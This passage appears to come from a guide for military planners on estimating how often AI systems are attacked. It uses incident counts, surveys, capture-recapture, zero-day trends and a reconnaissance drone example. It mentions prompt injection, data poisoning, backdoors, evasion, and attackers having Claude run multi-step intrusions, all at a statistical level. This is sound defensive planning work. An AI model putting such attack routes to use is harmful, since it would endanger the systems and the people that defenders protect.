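To estimate an attack rate from any number of recorded cases, a planner needs to know the exposure, meaning how many systems attackers could have reached and for how long. Twenty attacks in a year would be an emergency among 100 systems but a nuisance among a million.

### Count the systems at risk

Mengesha and colleagues show how much exposure matters using self-driving cars, whose crashes companies must report under US rules. Federal regulators recorded 537 incidents involving these cars in 2024, when they drove about 57 million miles, and 1,021 in 2025, when they drove about 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.4, even though the count nearly doubled. Part of the 2025 mileage is extrapolated, but the rate would still have fallen unless the true figure was below about 109 million miles.

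Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on data breaches that large financial firms suffered from AI-enabled cyberattacks, but gave up. Attackers don't report how many attacks they attempt, and nobody had counted the attempts that failed or went unnoticed. In the best available data, from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the entries didn't give the size of the firm, so the fall was probably noise. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and planners should be equally willing to write "unknown".

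Military planners have an advantage because program offices know how many systems they have fielded, but they still have to choose a unit of exposure that fits the attack. If 300 drones run the same recogniser, they count as one model exposed to training-data poisoning, not 300. For evasion, the natural unit is a flight over ground where an enemy had something to hide. If 280 of the drones spent the year on training ranges at home, only 20 were meaningfully exposed to evasion. For prompt injection, planners might count the outside documents that an assistant reads.

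### The rule of three

Suppose a program watches n comparable systems for a year and sees no attack. If each system has a chance p of suffering an attack during the year, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record is the one that would produce an empty record 5% of the time:

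(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 300 systems, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1% a year. The approximation is good with more than about 30 systems.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. A planner who wants a less cautious number can use 0.7/n, the rate that gives a 50% chance of a year with no cases. For 300 systems, that is about 0.2% a year.

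All this assumes that the program would have seen every attack. If it would have seen only a fraction d of them, the chance of a visible attack on each system is p × d, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the program would have detected one attack in twenty, the upper bound on the attack rate for 300 systems rises from 1% to 20%. Watching 300 systems with that chance of detection gives no tighter a bound than watching 15 systems perfectly.

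If the zero comes from the program's own files, d should be the chance that somebody notices an attack and recognises it as one. If it comes from the public record, d should be the whole inclusion probability, which is much smaller. For careful backdoors in systems whose owners make no special checks, the earlier judgement was a 1% to 15% chance of noticing. If investigators recognise half of the backdoors that owners notice, d is between 0.5% and 7.5%, and the bound for 300 separately trained models is between 13% and 200% a year. A bound of 200% means an average of two attacks a year on each model, so the empty record rules out almost nothing at that end of the range.

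Attacks also tend to come in campaigns. If the 300 systems come from 30 suppliers, and an attacker who breaches a supplier reaches all its systems at once, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the bound is about 10% even with perfect detection.

The same method works when the record holds a few cases. The planner replaces the 3 with a larger number:

| Recognised attacks | Number to use in place of 3 |
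| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 |

If the program recognises two attacks on its 300 systems and sees one attack in twenty, the best estimate is 2/15, or 13% a year, and the upper bound is 6.3/15, or 42%. The same method gives a lower bound of about 2%. This range is wide, but if both cases really were attacks, it is enough to show that such attacks are not extremely rare.

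All of these results depend on d, which nobody can determine from the record alone. Planners can learn something about the attacks they are missing by comparing two lists of attacks, asking practitioners in confidence, or searching stored data for past attacks.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists of its members. Biologists use it to count fish, and epidemiologists use it to correct counts of disease. The formula is:

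estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose one database holds 40 attacks and another holds 30, and 20 attacks appear in both. The second database contains half of the attacks in the first. If it also contains half of all attacks, its 30 entries imply a total of 60. The two databases together list 50 different attacks, so ten would be missing from both.

This works only if an attack's presence on one list tells you nothing about its chance of being on the other. Databases that rely on the same news reports badly violate that condition. Suppose adversaries carried out 600 attacks and newspapers covered 60 of them. One database picks up 40 of the 60, and the other independently picks up 30. On average they will share 20, and the formula will give 60, which is the number of attacks in the newspapers. The other 540 don't affect the calculation. Mengesha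 and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an estimate from those two would mostly measure press coverage.

The formula can also overestimate the total. Owners who report attacks to a confidential register may do so to stay out of the press, which would leave fewer cases on both lists. If the true total were 60 but the lists shared only five cases instead of 20, the formula would give 240. Poor matching can also inflate the estimate. Reports often leave out the victim's name, and an analyst who missed five of the 20 shared cases would estimate 80 instead of 60.

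Planners should therefore compare lists of attacks that were found in different ways, such as a contractor's incident files and the results of a technical search. Even then, the estimate will omit any attack that neither method could find.

### Asking practitioners in confidence

An anonymous survey can find attacks that system owners are reluctant to publish. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based systems or workflows, and asked those who said yes to describe what had happened. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes.

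| What the 24 described | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problems, such as botnets and cryptocurrency miners | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6%, described an attack on machine learning, and some of those reports are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In the third, job seekers gamed recruitment software. One respondent who reported poisoning said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described employees of a partner company who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work, a threat that a planner worried only about foreign hackers would overlook.

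The 3.6% depends on how the unclear answers are counted. It falls to 2.2% without the two doubtful vehicle cases, and rises to 10% if all nine unclassifiable answers were attacks on machine learning. With only five cases, chance alone gives a range of about 1% to 8%. The count also depends on which question people were answering. Elsewhere in the survey, one respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared tips with others. The five cases don't include this, although it is preparation for evading the filters.

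Planners also can't treat the 3.6% as a yearly rate per system, because the question had no time limit and the figure counts people. At least 56 respondents worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or were still moving them into production, so there may have been little to attack. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Members of that community may be more likely to have looked for attacks and noticed them.

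Most importantly, the survey removes most of the bias from attacks that victims keep private, but respondents can still report only attacks they detected and recognized as attacks. One respondent, for example, described a model that got worse because a single malware family had flooded its training data, and blamed a badly configured filter. That explanation is probably right, but an attacker could have produced the same symptoms. The two poisoning reports are best treated as a minimum, and the true number may be much higher.

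Vendors' surveys tend to report much higher figures. *Survey* (Seals, 2024) reports a poll of 300 US security and IT professionals for HackerOne, which sells security testing of AI systems. One third said their organisation had experienced an "AI-related security incident" in the past year, a phrase the announcement doesn't define. It could cover an employee who pasted a confidential file into a chatbot, or a phishing email that a criminal wrote with AI. The HackerOne figure should therefore be compared with the 17.3% in Grosse and colleagues who reported any circumvention, not the 3.6%, which makes the gap between the surveys about twofold instead of ninefold. If HackerOne had asked for descriptions, its figure might have shrunk in the same way.

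Both surveys predate the wide use of AI agents, so they provide little evidence about prompt injection today. Before using a newer survey, a planner should check whether respondents were asked for descriptions, what period the survey covered, and whether its sponsor sells a remedy.

Surveys can also measure how much a register misses. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer body. From this they suggest that one kind of investment scam may have about 20 times as many victims as the FBI receives complaints. A planner could do the same on a small scale. If contractors privately describe 25 attacks that they recognised, and five of those are in the public record, the chance of a recognised attack becoming public is about 20% for that group. This doesn't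 measure the chance that a victim recognises an attack in the first place.

### Searching stored data for old attacks

Defenders who keep their data can search it later for attacks that nobody noticed at the time. The best-known example is a study of zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used the security company Symantec's records of about 300 million different files downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008.

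They started with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and its software, found the antivirus signatures linked to each one, and collected the fingerprints of every file those signatures had caught. They then searched the old download records for the same fingerprints. If a malicious file had appeared on somebody's computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

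The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before on average. *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* describes these durations as lower bounds, because the attacks may have begun before the first recorded file.

Slow discovery affects this estimate, as it did the audit. If attacks on AI also took 312 days on average to surface, only about 41% of those begun during a year would surface before the year ended. In the example of 300 systems with a one in twenty chance of eventual detection, the upper bound on the attack rate would rise from 20% to about 49%.

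The results also allow a test of capture-recapture with two lists made by different methods. The search found 18 zero-days, Symantec's analysts had reported 31 for the same period, and seven were on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 31 / 7, or about 80, of which 42 were known. With only seven shared cases, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 55 to 125. The yearly counts that Bilge and Dumitras quote for the analysts' list also add up to 43, not 31, and using 43 would raise the estimate to about 110.

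Missed attacks could make the estimate too high or too low, and they matter more than the arithmetic. The search could not detect attacks through websites and mostly missed those in documents such as PDFs, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Attacks on a handful of organisations could escape both the search and the analysts, which makes the estimate too low.

Those narrow attacks matter most to a military planner. Fifteen of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 computers each before disclosure. Together they reached about 236 of the 11 million computers, or one in 47,000, assuming no computer appears twice. Somebody who watched 300 of the 11 million, chosen at random, would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the fifteen attacks, even with perfect detection. The rule of three would have given a correct bound of 1% for an average computer, but that bound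 would have been useless to the organisations the attackers had picked.

An AI program can copy the method if it keeps its training data, model versions, and the deployed system's inputs and outputs. When someone discovers a poisoned dataset, a trigger phrase or a hidden instruction, the program can then search this archive for it. Anthropic's review of its old test runs was a search of this kind.

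The main weakness is that the search needs something to look for. Bilge and Dumitras could find only zero-days that used flaws somebody had since discovered. They also missed 24 zero-days that the analysts had reported, in most cases because the attackers had varied the malicious file between copies and the fingerprints didn't match. The problem is worse for evasion. An altered picture of a launcher may never occur twice, so an analyst would have to search for a pattern of net or paint instead of an exact copy. The search would also miss any backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered.

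### Do attackers simply have cheaper routes?

Few attacks may be recorded because attackers have easier ways to get what they want, which is a simpler explanation than poor detection. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users come through each year unharmed, even though almost all of them have some weakness, because an attack on many people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) makes the general case that many technically possible attacks never happen because they don't scale.

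This fits the ATLAS incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials or unprotected servers. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, one practitioner said that traditional attacks also work on AI systems and still seem to be the most common. But this pattern doesn't show that careful attacks are rare, because a catalogue would also be full of crude attacks if careful ones were common but went unseen.

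The argument is also about criminals who need a profit. Herley accepts that guarding against every attack is "appropriate in high-assurance settings", and a weapon system presumably counts as one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attacks which take effort for each victim will reach only a tiny fraction of people, because attackers save them for the most valuable targets. The same reasoning therefore predicts few careful attacks on the average system but a disproportionate number on a valuable military one.

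States still have limited budgets and few skilled staff, so cost matters to them too. In the invented example below, an attacker can steal a password for $20,000, with a 10% chance of achieving the goal, or poison the training data for $50,000, with a 2% chance. The figures below are the attacker's average gain after costs.

| Attacker | Steal a password | Poison the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal, for whom success is worth $1 million | +$80,000 | −$30,000 |
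| State, for which success is worth $10 million | +$980,000 | +$150,000 |
| The same state, after better security cuts the password's chance to 0.1% | −$10,000 | +$150,000 |

The criminal never poisons the data. The state would find poisoning worthwhile but has a better option, so observers would see no poisoning from either. Once the owner blocks that option, poisoning becomes the state's best choice, although nothing about poisoning has changed.

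Something like this happened with bank cards. According to *The Iterated Weakest Link*, after British banks introduced chip-based checks in shops and cash machines, criminals kept cloning British cards but quickly switched to withdrawing the cash from foreign machines that lacked the checks. The banks had expected some kinds of fraud to fall but did not foresee how fast the criminals would adapt.

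Attacks may be rare because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Planners can check whether this applies to their own system by asking what an adversary would want from it and how the adversary could most easily get it. If an enemy wants a recogniser to miss a launcher, covering the launcher with a tarpaulin may be enough, so there is little reason to expect poisoning. A tarpaulin won't help if the enemy wants every recogniser in the fleet to fail on one particular day. Planners also can't infer much from a low rate of poisoning on commercial systems with weak passwords if their own system is on an isolated network with vetted staff, because its owner has already closed the routes that most attackers use.

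### How little an empty record can settle

Bayes' rule shows how far an empty record should change a planner's mind. Take two hypotheses about the 300 systems. Under "rare", each system has a 1% chance of suffering an attack in a year, and under "common" it has a 10% chance. The rule is:

P(common, given no cases) = P(common) × P(no cases if common) / [P(common) × P(no cases if common) + P(rare) × P(no cases if rare)]

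When each attack has a one in twenty chance of being detected, the chance of seeing no cases is 22% if attacks are common and 86% if they are rare. A planner who first thought the two equally likely would, after seeing no cases, put the chance that attacks are common at 21%. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of detection, along with the upper bound from the rule of three.

| Chance of seeing an attack | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Chance that attacks are common, starting from 50% |
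| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 1% | 100% | 43% |

With good detection, the empty record settles the question. At 1% it barely moves the planner, who started at 50% and finishes at 43%.

In practice the planner doesn't know the chance of detection either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, whatever the rate of attacks. An empty record then leaves four possibilities:

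| | Attacks are rare | Attacks are common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection is good (50%) | 11% | Practically zero |
| Detection is poor (1%) | 50% | 38% |

Each of the four possibilities began at 25%. The chance that attacks are common has fallen from 50% to 38%, so the empty record is mild evidence that they are rare. The chance that detection is poor has risen more, from 50% to 88%. The planner has therefore learned more about the program's own monitoring than about the adversary, and the sensible response is to test the monitoring.

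Testing the chance of detection usually costs less than watching more systems. Raising that chance from 1% to 5% helps as much as watching 1,500 systems instead of 300. If the operators catch four of ten attacks in an unannounced red-team test, the chance of detection is probably between 12% and 74%. The cautious choice, 12%, gives an upper bound on the attack rate of about 8% a year for 300 systems with no recorded attack. If the operators catch none of the ten, the test gives no lower limit above zero for the chance of detection, so the planner cannot put an upper bound on the attack rate.

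## Read technique frequencies and trends

A technique frequency is the share of recorded attacks that used a given technique. Planners like these shares because they can calculate them without the hardest parts of estimating a rate, which are counting the systems at risk and guessing how many attacks went unseen. But the recorded share reliably matches the share among all attacks only if every kind of attack is equally likely to reach the record.

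### How shares go wrong

Suppose adversaries carry out 500 attacks in a year, and each kind of attack has its own (invented) chance of reaching the record.

| Attack | Carried out | Chance of reaching the record | Recorded | Share of the record | Share of the attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70% | 20% |
| Evasion | 100 | 10% | 10 | 23% | 20% |
| Poisoning | 300 | 1% | 3 | 7% | 60% |

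Poisoning makes up 7% of the record and 60% of the attacks. Evasion comes out about right, but only because its chance of reaching the record happens to be close to the average. In general:

recorded share = true share × (inclusion probability of that kind / average inclusion probability)

Of the 500 attacks, 43 reached the record, so the average is 8.6%. For poisoning, the formula gives 60% × 1/8.6, or 7%.

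Because the formula contains only a ratio, a change that applies equally to all kinds of attack does not affect the shares. If every owner published half as often, the record would shrink to about 21 entries with roughly the same mix. But a change to only one kind shifts the shares of all the others. If chatbot owners began to publish twice as many prompt injections, evasion's share would drop from 23% to 14%, although nothing about evasion had changed.

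Planners can in principle estimate the true number of attacks by dividing each recorded count by its inclusion probability, but they know that probability only roughly. If the chance that a poisoning attack is recorded could be between 0.3% and 3%, the three recorded cases represent between 100 and 1,000 attacks, and poisoning's true share is between 33% and 83%. In about 5% of years, the record would by chance contain no poisoning cases, and this method would then estimate zero poisoning attacks whatever probability planners used.

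It is more useful to ask how large a difference in visibility would reverse the ranking. The record in the example holds ten prompt injections for every poisoning, so poisoning is the more common attack if a prompt injection is more than ten times as likely as a poisoning to reach the record. The earlier judgements put the chance of a public entry at 0.7% to 8% for an instruction hidden in a document, and at roughly 0.14% to 1.5% for a careful backdoor. The ratio could therefore range from about 0.5 to more than 50, so the record doesn't settle which attack is more common. Among the first 38 ATLAS case studies, evasion incidents outnumber poisoning incidents by only four to two, which a twofold difference in visibility would be enough to explain.

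### Who observed the attacks

Published tables of technique frequencies come from very different kinds of observers. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 attack scenarios to find out which techniques are most common. It calls all 93 "real-world", but 55 come from the research literature, 26 from ATLAS and only 12 from the AI Incident Database. In most of these cases the observer was also the attacker, a researcher who devised an attack and wrote it up, so the collection shows what researchers choose to study. The search for papers also used terms such as "data poisoning", "backdoor attack" and "adversarial example", which helped make those attacks common in the results.

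The study lists the tactics, or steps of an attack, in the 12 database cases and in the 14 well-known papers that the search started from. Counting the rows shows that tactic frequencies differ greatly between the two groups.

| Tactic | 12 database cases | 14 papers | All 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting into the victim's system (initial access) | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| Avoiding the victim's defences | 8% | 57% | 35% |
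| Preparing the attack on the model | 67% | 100% | 85% |

Researchers who attack their own copy of a model don't need to break in, so the zero for initial access reflects laboratory conditions. The figures in the last column depend on the ratio of papers to incidents the team combined. If the team pooled the 12 database cases with all 55 items from the literature, and those items resembled the 14 papers, initial access would fall to 9%.

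Some of the 12 database cases are also not clear examples of attacks on AI. They include the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund; the killing of four rhinos by poachers who got past a South African park's security system; and tests that Tencent's security researchers ran on a Tesla. Removing these cases would change the percentages in the first column.

Far more data exists on ordinary hacking, but the technique frequencies reported there also depend on the observer. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, compared 22 public threat reports from 2022 and 2023 in its *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. It found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques (narrower variants) appeared in none of the reports. Companies that run their customers' security or respond to break-ins reported two to three times as many different techniques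 as sources that relied only on software alerts or on public reporting. The institute adds that large differences in reported frequency often come from data that are not comparable.

Some of these gaps come from the software that raises the alerts. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules that three commercial products use to detect attacks on computers. Each product had rules for only 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, and 53 techniques had no rule in any of the three. Without the rules that the products rate as low or medium risk, coverage fell to about 25%. Some techniques have no rule because they happen outside the victim's computers, and others because a rule would raise too many false alarms. A frequency table built from these alerts will show zero for such techniques, however often attackers use them.

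Combining sources fills gaps that are specific to one source. Splunk's *Macro-ATT&CK 2024* pools more than 2,400 observations from 2020 to 2024, and almost every technique now has at least one. Splunk's analysts also list the techniques that at least three of four organisations ranked in their top 15 for 2024, in case one unusual source has distorted the averages. This doesn't help with attacks that all four organisations would miss.

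*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws only on what Anthropic observed. It sorts the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude into ATT&CK's categories. These people used AI to attack ordinary computers, so the figures don't measure attacks on AI. Of the accounts, 560 (67%) used the model to develop malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Planners should also check what each percentage is a share of, because lateral movement appears in 6.5% of the accounts but makes up only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions that Anthropic recorded.

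Anthropic's data covers only what people ask Claude to do, so it misses an intruder who moves through a network by hand or with another company's model. The table includes an account only if it attracted the attention of Anthropic's safeguards or investigators and then revealed enough detail for the team to classify its techniques. Someone who asks for a complete piece of malware probably meets both conditions more easily than someone who asks a few innocent-looking questions about a network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly to prepare, which is plausible, but the 6.5% isn't an estimate of how often intruders move laterally.

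The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have to have become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a big improvement for half a year, so some of the rise is probably real. Comparisons with the next edition will be harder, because Anthropic has updated its detection to look for the techniques that the highest-risk accounts used. It will probably find more of those techniques whether or not they have become more common.

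Red teams also use a different mix of techniques from real attackers, which matters because ATLAS contains nearly three exercises for every incident. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* (Shank and Nahorney, 2026) compares red-team work with real intrusions seen by Expel, which monitors its customers' networks. Red teams accounted for 32.2% of cloud incidents, though only 2.5% of all incidents were in the cloud. On individual computers, attempts to obtain credentials were 17 percentage points more common in red-team work, and attempts to avoid defences were 13 points more common in real attacks. No red team tested whether it could take data out, partly because clients may not allow it.

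Shank and Nahorney blame incentives, because clients reward a red team that gets in and may doubt one that doesn't. Researchers who attack AI systems probably face similar incentives, since a paper about a successful attack is easier to publish than one about a failed attack.

Expel's figures for real attackers cover only those who set off an alert. In the cloud, lateral movement appeared only in red-team exercises, and Shank and Nahorney suggest that real attackers may not need it. But Expel may also have removed intruders before they could move, or missed the ones who moved quietly. The number of cases is probably small. About 17 of every 1,000 incidents would be real attacks on cloud systems, and finding no lateral movement in 17 cases is compatible with it occurring in up to about 16% of such attacks.

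Shank and Nahorney advise red teams to match their techniques to the frequencies in real attacks. This would make exercises more realistic, and their advice to test persistence and data theft more often is sound. But a red team that copied only the intrusions Expel caught would mostly test Expel's ability to detect attacks like those it has already detected.

### Why yearly counts rise

A trend has the same problem as a share, with years in place of kinds of attack. The expected number of recorded attacks in a year is:

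recorded attacks = systems in use × attacks per system × inclusion probability

Any of the filters between an attack and the record can change the inclusion probability from one year to the next. Suppose a database records 10 prompt injections one year and 60 the next. Meanwhile, the number of assistants in use triples, the share of attacks that owners notice rises from 20% to 30%, and the share of published cases that journalists cover rises from 30% to 40%. Together these changes account for the whole sixfold increase, so the number of attacks per assistant has not changed.

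AI use is growing quickly, so a rise in recorded attacks may not mean that each system is attacked more often. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Even if detection did not change, recorded attacks could have tripled that year while attacks per dollar of spending fell by more than a quarter. Spending is a crude measure of exposure, because a firm can spend more without running more systems.

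### Google's counts of exploited zero-days

Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days is useful for learning to read trends because its analysts explain why the count changes. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, counted 58 in 2021, compared with 25 in 2020 and a previous record of 28. She concluded that attackers had probably increased their use of zero-days somewhat, but that better detection and disclosure explained most of the rise.

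Detection appears to have improved, since the number of people and organisations credited with finding zero-days doubled from 10 to 20, and software companies found 17 in their own products, up from 5. Disclosure appears to have improved too. Apple began in November 2020, and Google's Android team in January 2021, to say in their security notices whether attackers might already have exploited a flaw. Anonymous finders reported 12 of the 2021 cases, which the public would probably never have heard of without the new notices.

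Without those 12, the count for 2021 would be 46, or 84% above 2020. Also removing the 12 extra zero-days that companies found in their own products would leave 34, or 36% above 2020. The second subtraction probably goes too far, because companies also find more when there is more to find. The number of credited finders has a similar weakness, because it includes only people who found something. These figures fit Stone's conclusion but don't rule out a real increase. In mid-2021, Google's *How we protect users from 0-day attacks* (2021) had attributed the rise to both more use and more detection.

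The count fell 40% the next year, from a revised 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022 (Stone, 2023, *The ups and downs of 0-days*). The number of organisations credited with finds barely changed, from 20 to 18 (Google, 2023), so a collapse in detection effort probably doesn't explain the drop. But Stone warns against treating it as a clear success, because some Android phones went so long without patches that attackers could use publicly known flaws instead of zero-days. Those attacks had the same effect on the victim, but the count excludes them.

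Google also keeps finding zero-days from earlier years, and the table compares figures it gave at different times. The earlier figure for 2020 follows from Google's mid-2021 statement that there had been 33 zero-days so far that year, 11 more than in all of 2020. *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), a summary of Google's 2024 report by Thailand's cyber emergency team, ThaiCERT, gives the figure of 63 for 2022 and the earlier figures for 2023 and 2024.

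| Year of the attacks | Earlier count | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 22 | 25 |
| 2021 | 58 | 69 |
| 2022 | 41 | 63 |
| 2023 | 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | Not yet revised |

Every revision raised the count, so comparing a recent year with an older one is biased towards showing a decline. The 40% drop in 2022 came from comparing a 2021 count that had had time to grow, 69, with a 2022 count that hadn't, 41. The earlier counts for the two years, 58 and 41, differ by 29%, and the later ones, 69 and 63, by only 9%. Some of the increase from 41 to 63 may come from a change of method, because different teams at Google produced the two figures, which is another reason not to combine numbers from different editions. A planner who compared the 41 for 2022 with the 98 for 2023 would think that zero-days had more than doubled, but the rise from 63 to 98, both from the same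 report, is 56%.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) has the latest count, 90 zero-days for 2025. It reports that the yearly total has settled into a range of 60 to 100, but cautions that the total includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and may change as more past cases come to light. A stable total could also hide opposite trends, such as a rise in attacks and a decline in detection.

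- They counted 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the border of a network, and think the true number is higher. Most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders.
- Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to attack, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.
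- Zero-days in mobile phones rose from 9 to 15, partly because several attacks each used three or more flaws and partly because researchers recovered more of these chains in full. One attack can therefore add three to the count, so the number of flaws can rise faster than the number of attacks.

### When a comparison over time works

A ratio between two years can be informative even when most attacks never reach the record:

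recorded this year / recorded last year = (attacks this year / attacks last year) × (inclusion probability this year / inclusion probability last year)

If the inclusion probability is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio of recorded attacks, so the planner doesn't need to know it. For example, if 2% of attacks reach the record and attacks double from 500 to 1,000, the recorded number will rise from about 10 to about 20. The ratio doesn't show whether each system faces more attacks, because the number of systems may have doubled too.

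Small counts also make the ratio noisy. A rise from 10 to 20 recorded cases is compatible with anything from a slight fall in attacks to a nearly fivefold increase. A rise from 100 to 200 narrows the range to an increase of about 1.6 to 2.6 times, but few kinds of attack on AI have that many recorded cases.

Nobody can prove that the inclusion probability stayed the same, but planners can look for signs that it didn't.

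- Find out whether an owner, a regulator or a database changed its rules on disclosure or scope. The new notices from Apple and Android are an example. If the rules changed, start a new series at that date.
- Count how many organisations search for this kind of attack, including those that found nothing. A list of credited finders is a poor substitute.
- Compare counts made after the same delay, for example four months after the end of each year, or leave out the latest year.
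- Look at how old the attacks were when they came to light. If this year's entries include many attacks that began years ago, somebody has probably started to look harder, and the rise will be partly a backlog.
- Repeat the same unannounced red-team test each year. This is the only check on the list that measures detection directly.

Planners can also compare recorded attacks with ordinary failures, such as wrong answers from chatbots, which reach the AI Incident Database through the same journalists and volunteers as attacks on chatbots. If both tripled, growth in use and press attention would explain the whole rise in recorded attacks. If recorded attacks tripled while ordinary failures stayed level, that would be much better evidence that attacks had become more common. The method assumes that detection improved equally for both, and it fails if security firms begin to look for attacks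 in particular.

### Uses that don't depend on the missing attacks

A single confirmed incident proves that somebody has used a technique, whether a table lists its frequency as 67% or 0.1%. A technique's absence from a table doesn't show that attackers avoid it, and neither does a lower maturity label from MITRE. In Cyentia's comparison, more than a third of ATT&CK's techniques were missing from all 22 reports, even though ATT&CK's analysts list techniques based on evidence that attackers use them.

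Recorded counts are also lower bounds. Attackers exploited at least 69 zero-days in 2021, and at least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the year that Anthropic studied. Dividing such a count by a reliable count of the systems at risk gives a minimum rate. The bound holds only if the planner first removes duplicates and doubtful cases. A technique's share of the record is not a lower bound on its share of attacks, because other techniques are also undercounted. In the opening example, prompt injection makes up 70% of the record but only 20% of the attacks.

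The most useful part of the record is often the detail of how an attack worked. Guru and colleagues describe a spying campaign that received their maximum risk score, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The difference was that the attackers had built tools that let Claude carry out many steps in sequence and decide what to try next. A table of frequencies would not show this, but a tester could build a similar sequence from the written account. But these details come from attacks that somebody caught, which may be less inventive than the rest. Stone found only two novel zero-days among the 58 from 2021, but novel methods may also be harder to detect.

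Testers can learn a lot from a single account of an attack, even if they don't know how common such attacks are. The report by Charrier and colleagues describes several suspicious image files that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal between July 2024 and February 2025, apparently after victims had received them over WhatsApp. The files exploited a flaw in the software that Samsung phones use to open pictures. When a Samsung service that provides AI features opened one of these files during its periodic scan of the phone's pictures, the attackers could run their own code and reach all the user's photos and videos. They did not need to fool any model. A military recogniser also has to open every picture before it can classify it, so testers can send it malformed files as well as misleading ones.

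## Write the threat plan and divide the testing time

A threat planner has to assign test days to attacks without knowing how often most of them happen. In the procedure below, the planner considers frequency only after describing the mission, the attacker and the system, which a program can largely learn about for itself. The example is an invented reconnaissance system with 40 test days. A recogniser on a drone finds vehicles in the pictures, and a language-model assistant reads web pages and drafts a report for an analyst.

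### Describe the mission and the attacker

The plan should begin with what the commander will use the system for and what harm a failure would do. A use like "find rocket launchers from 10,000 feet, in time for artillery to hit them" lets testers work out which misses matter and how high to fly, whereas "find vehicles" is too vague to test against.

The plan should then name the attacker, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker can access. In the example, the attacker is a state that has an army and an intelligence service and wants its launchers to survive. The Department of War's cyber manual calls for programs to work through possible attacks in a wargame with operators, design engineers, and people who play the attackers and the defenders. This mix helps because an engineer may know that some training pictures came from a hobbyists' website, and an operator may know that analysts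 rarely open the pages behind a summary.

### List the attacks that this access allows

Planners who start from the attacker's access, rather than from a catalogue of published attacks, will also find some attacks that nobody has recorded.

| What the attacker can do | Attack to list |
| --- | --- |
| Publish web pages that the assistant may read | Prompt injection |
| Choose how its own vehicles look from the air | Evasion |
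| Recover a crashed drone | Model theft, and evasion rehearsed on the real model |
| Post pictures online, or bribe someone who labels them | Poisoning |
| Publish a doctored model that the developer may build on | Backdoor |

According to CSET's *Hacking AI*, a primer from a Georgetown University think tank, some weaknesses in machine learning can be exploited with little or no access to the victim's systems, which gives defenders less chance to detect an attack. The first two rows cover attacks of this kind, so a list based on access will include attacks that the public record tends to miss.

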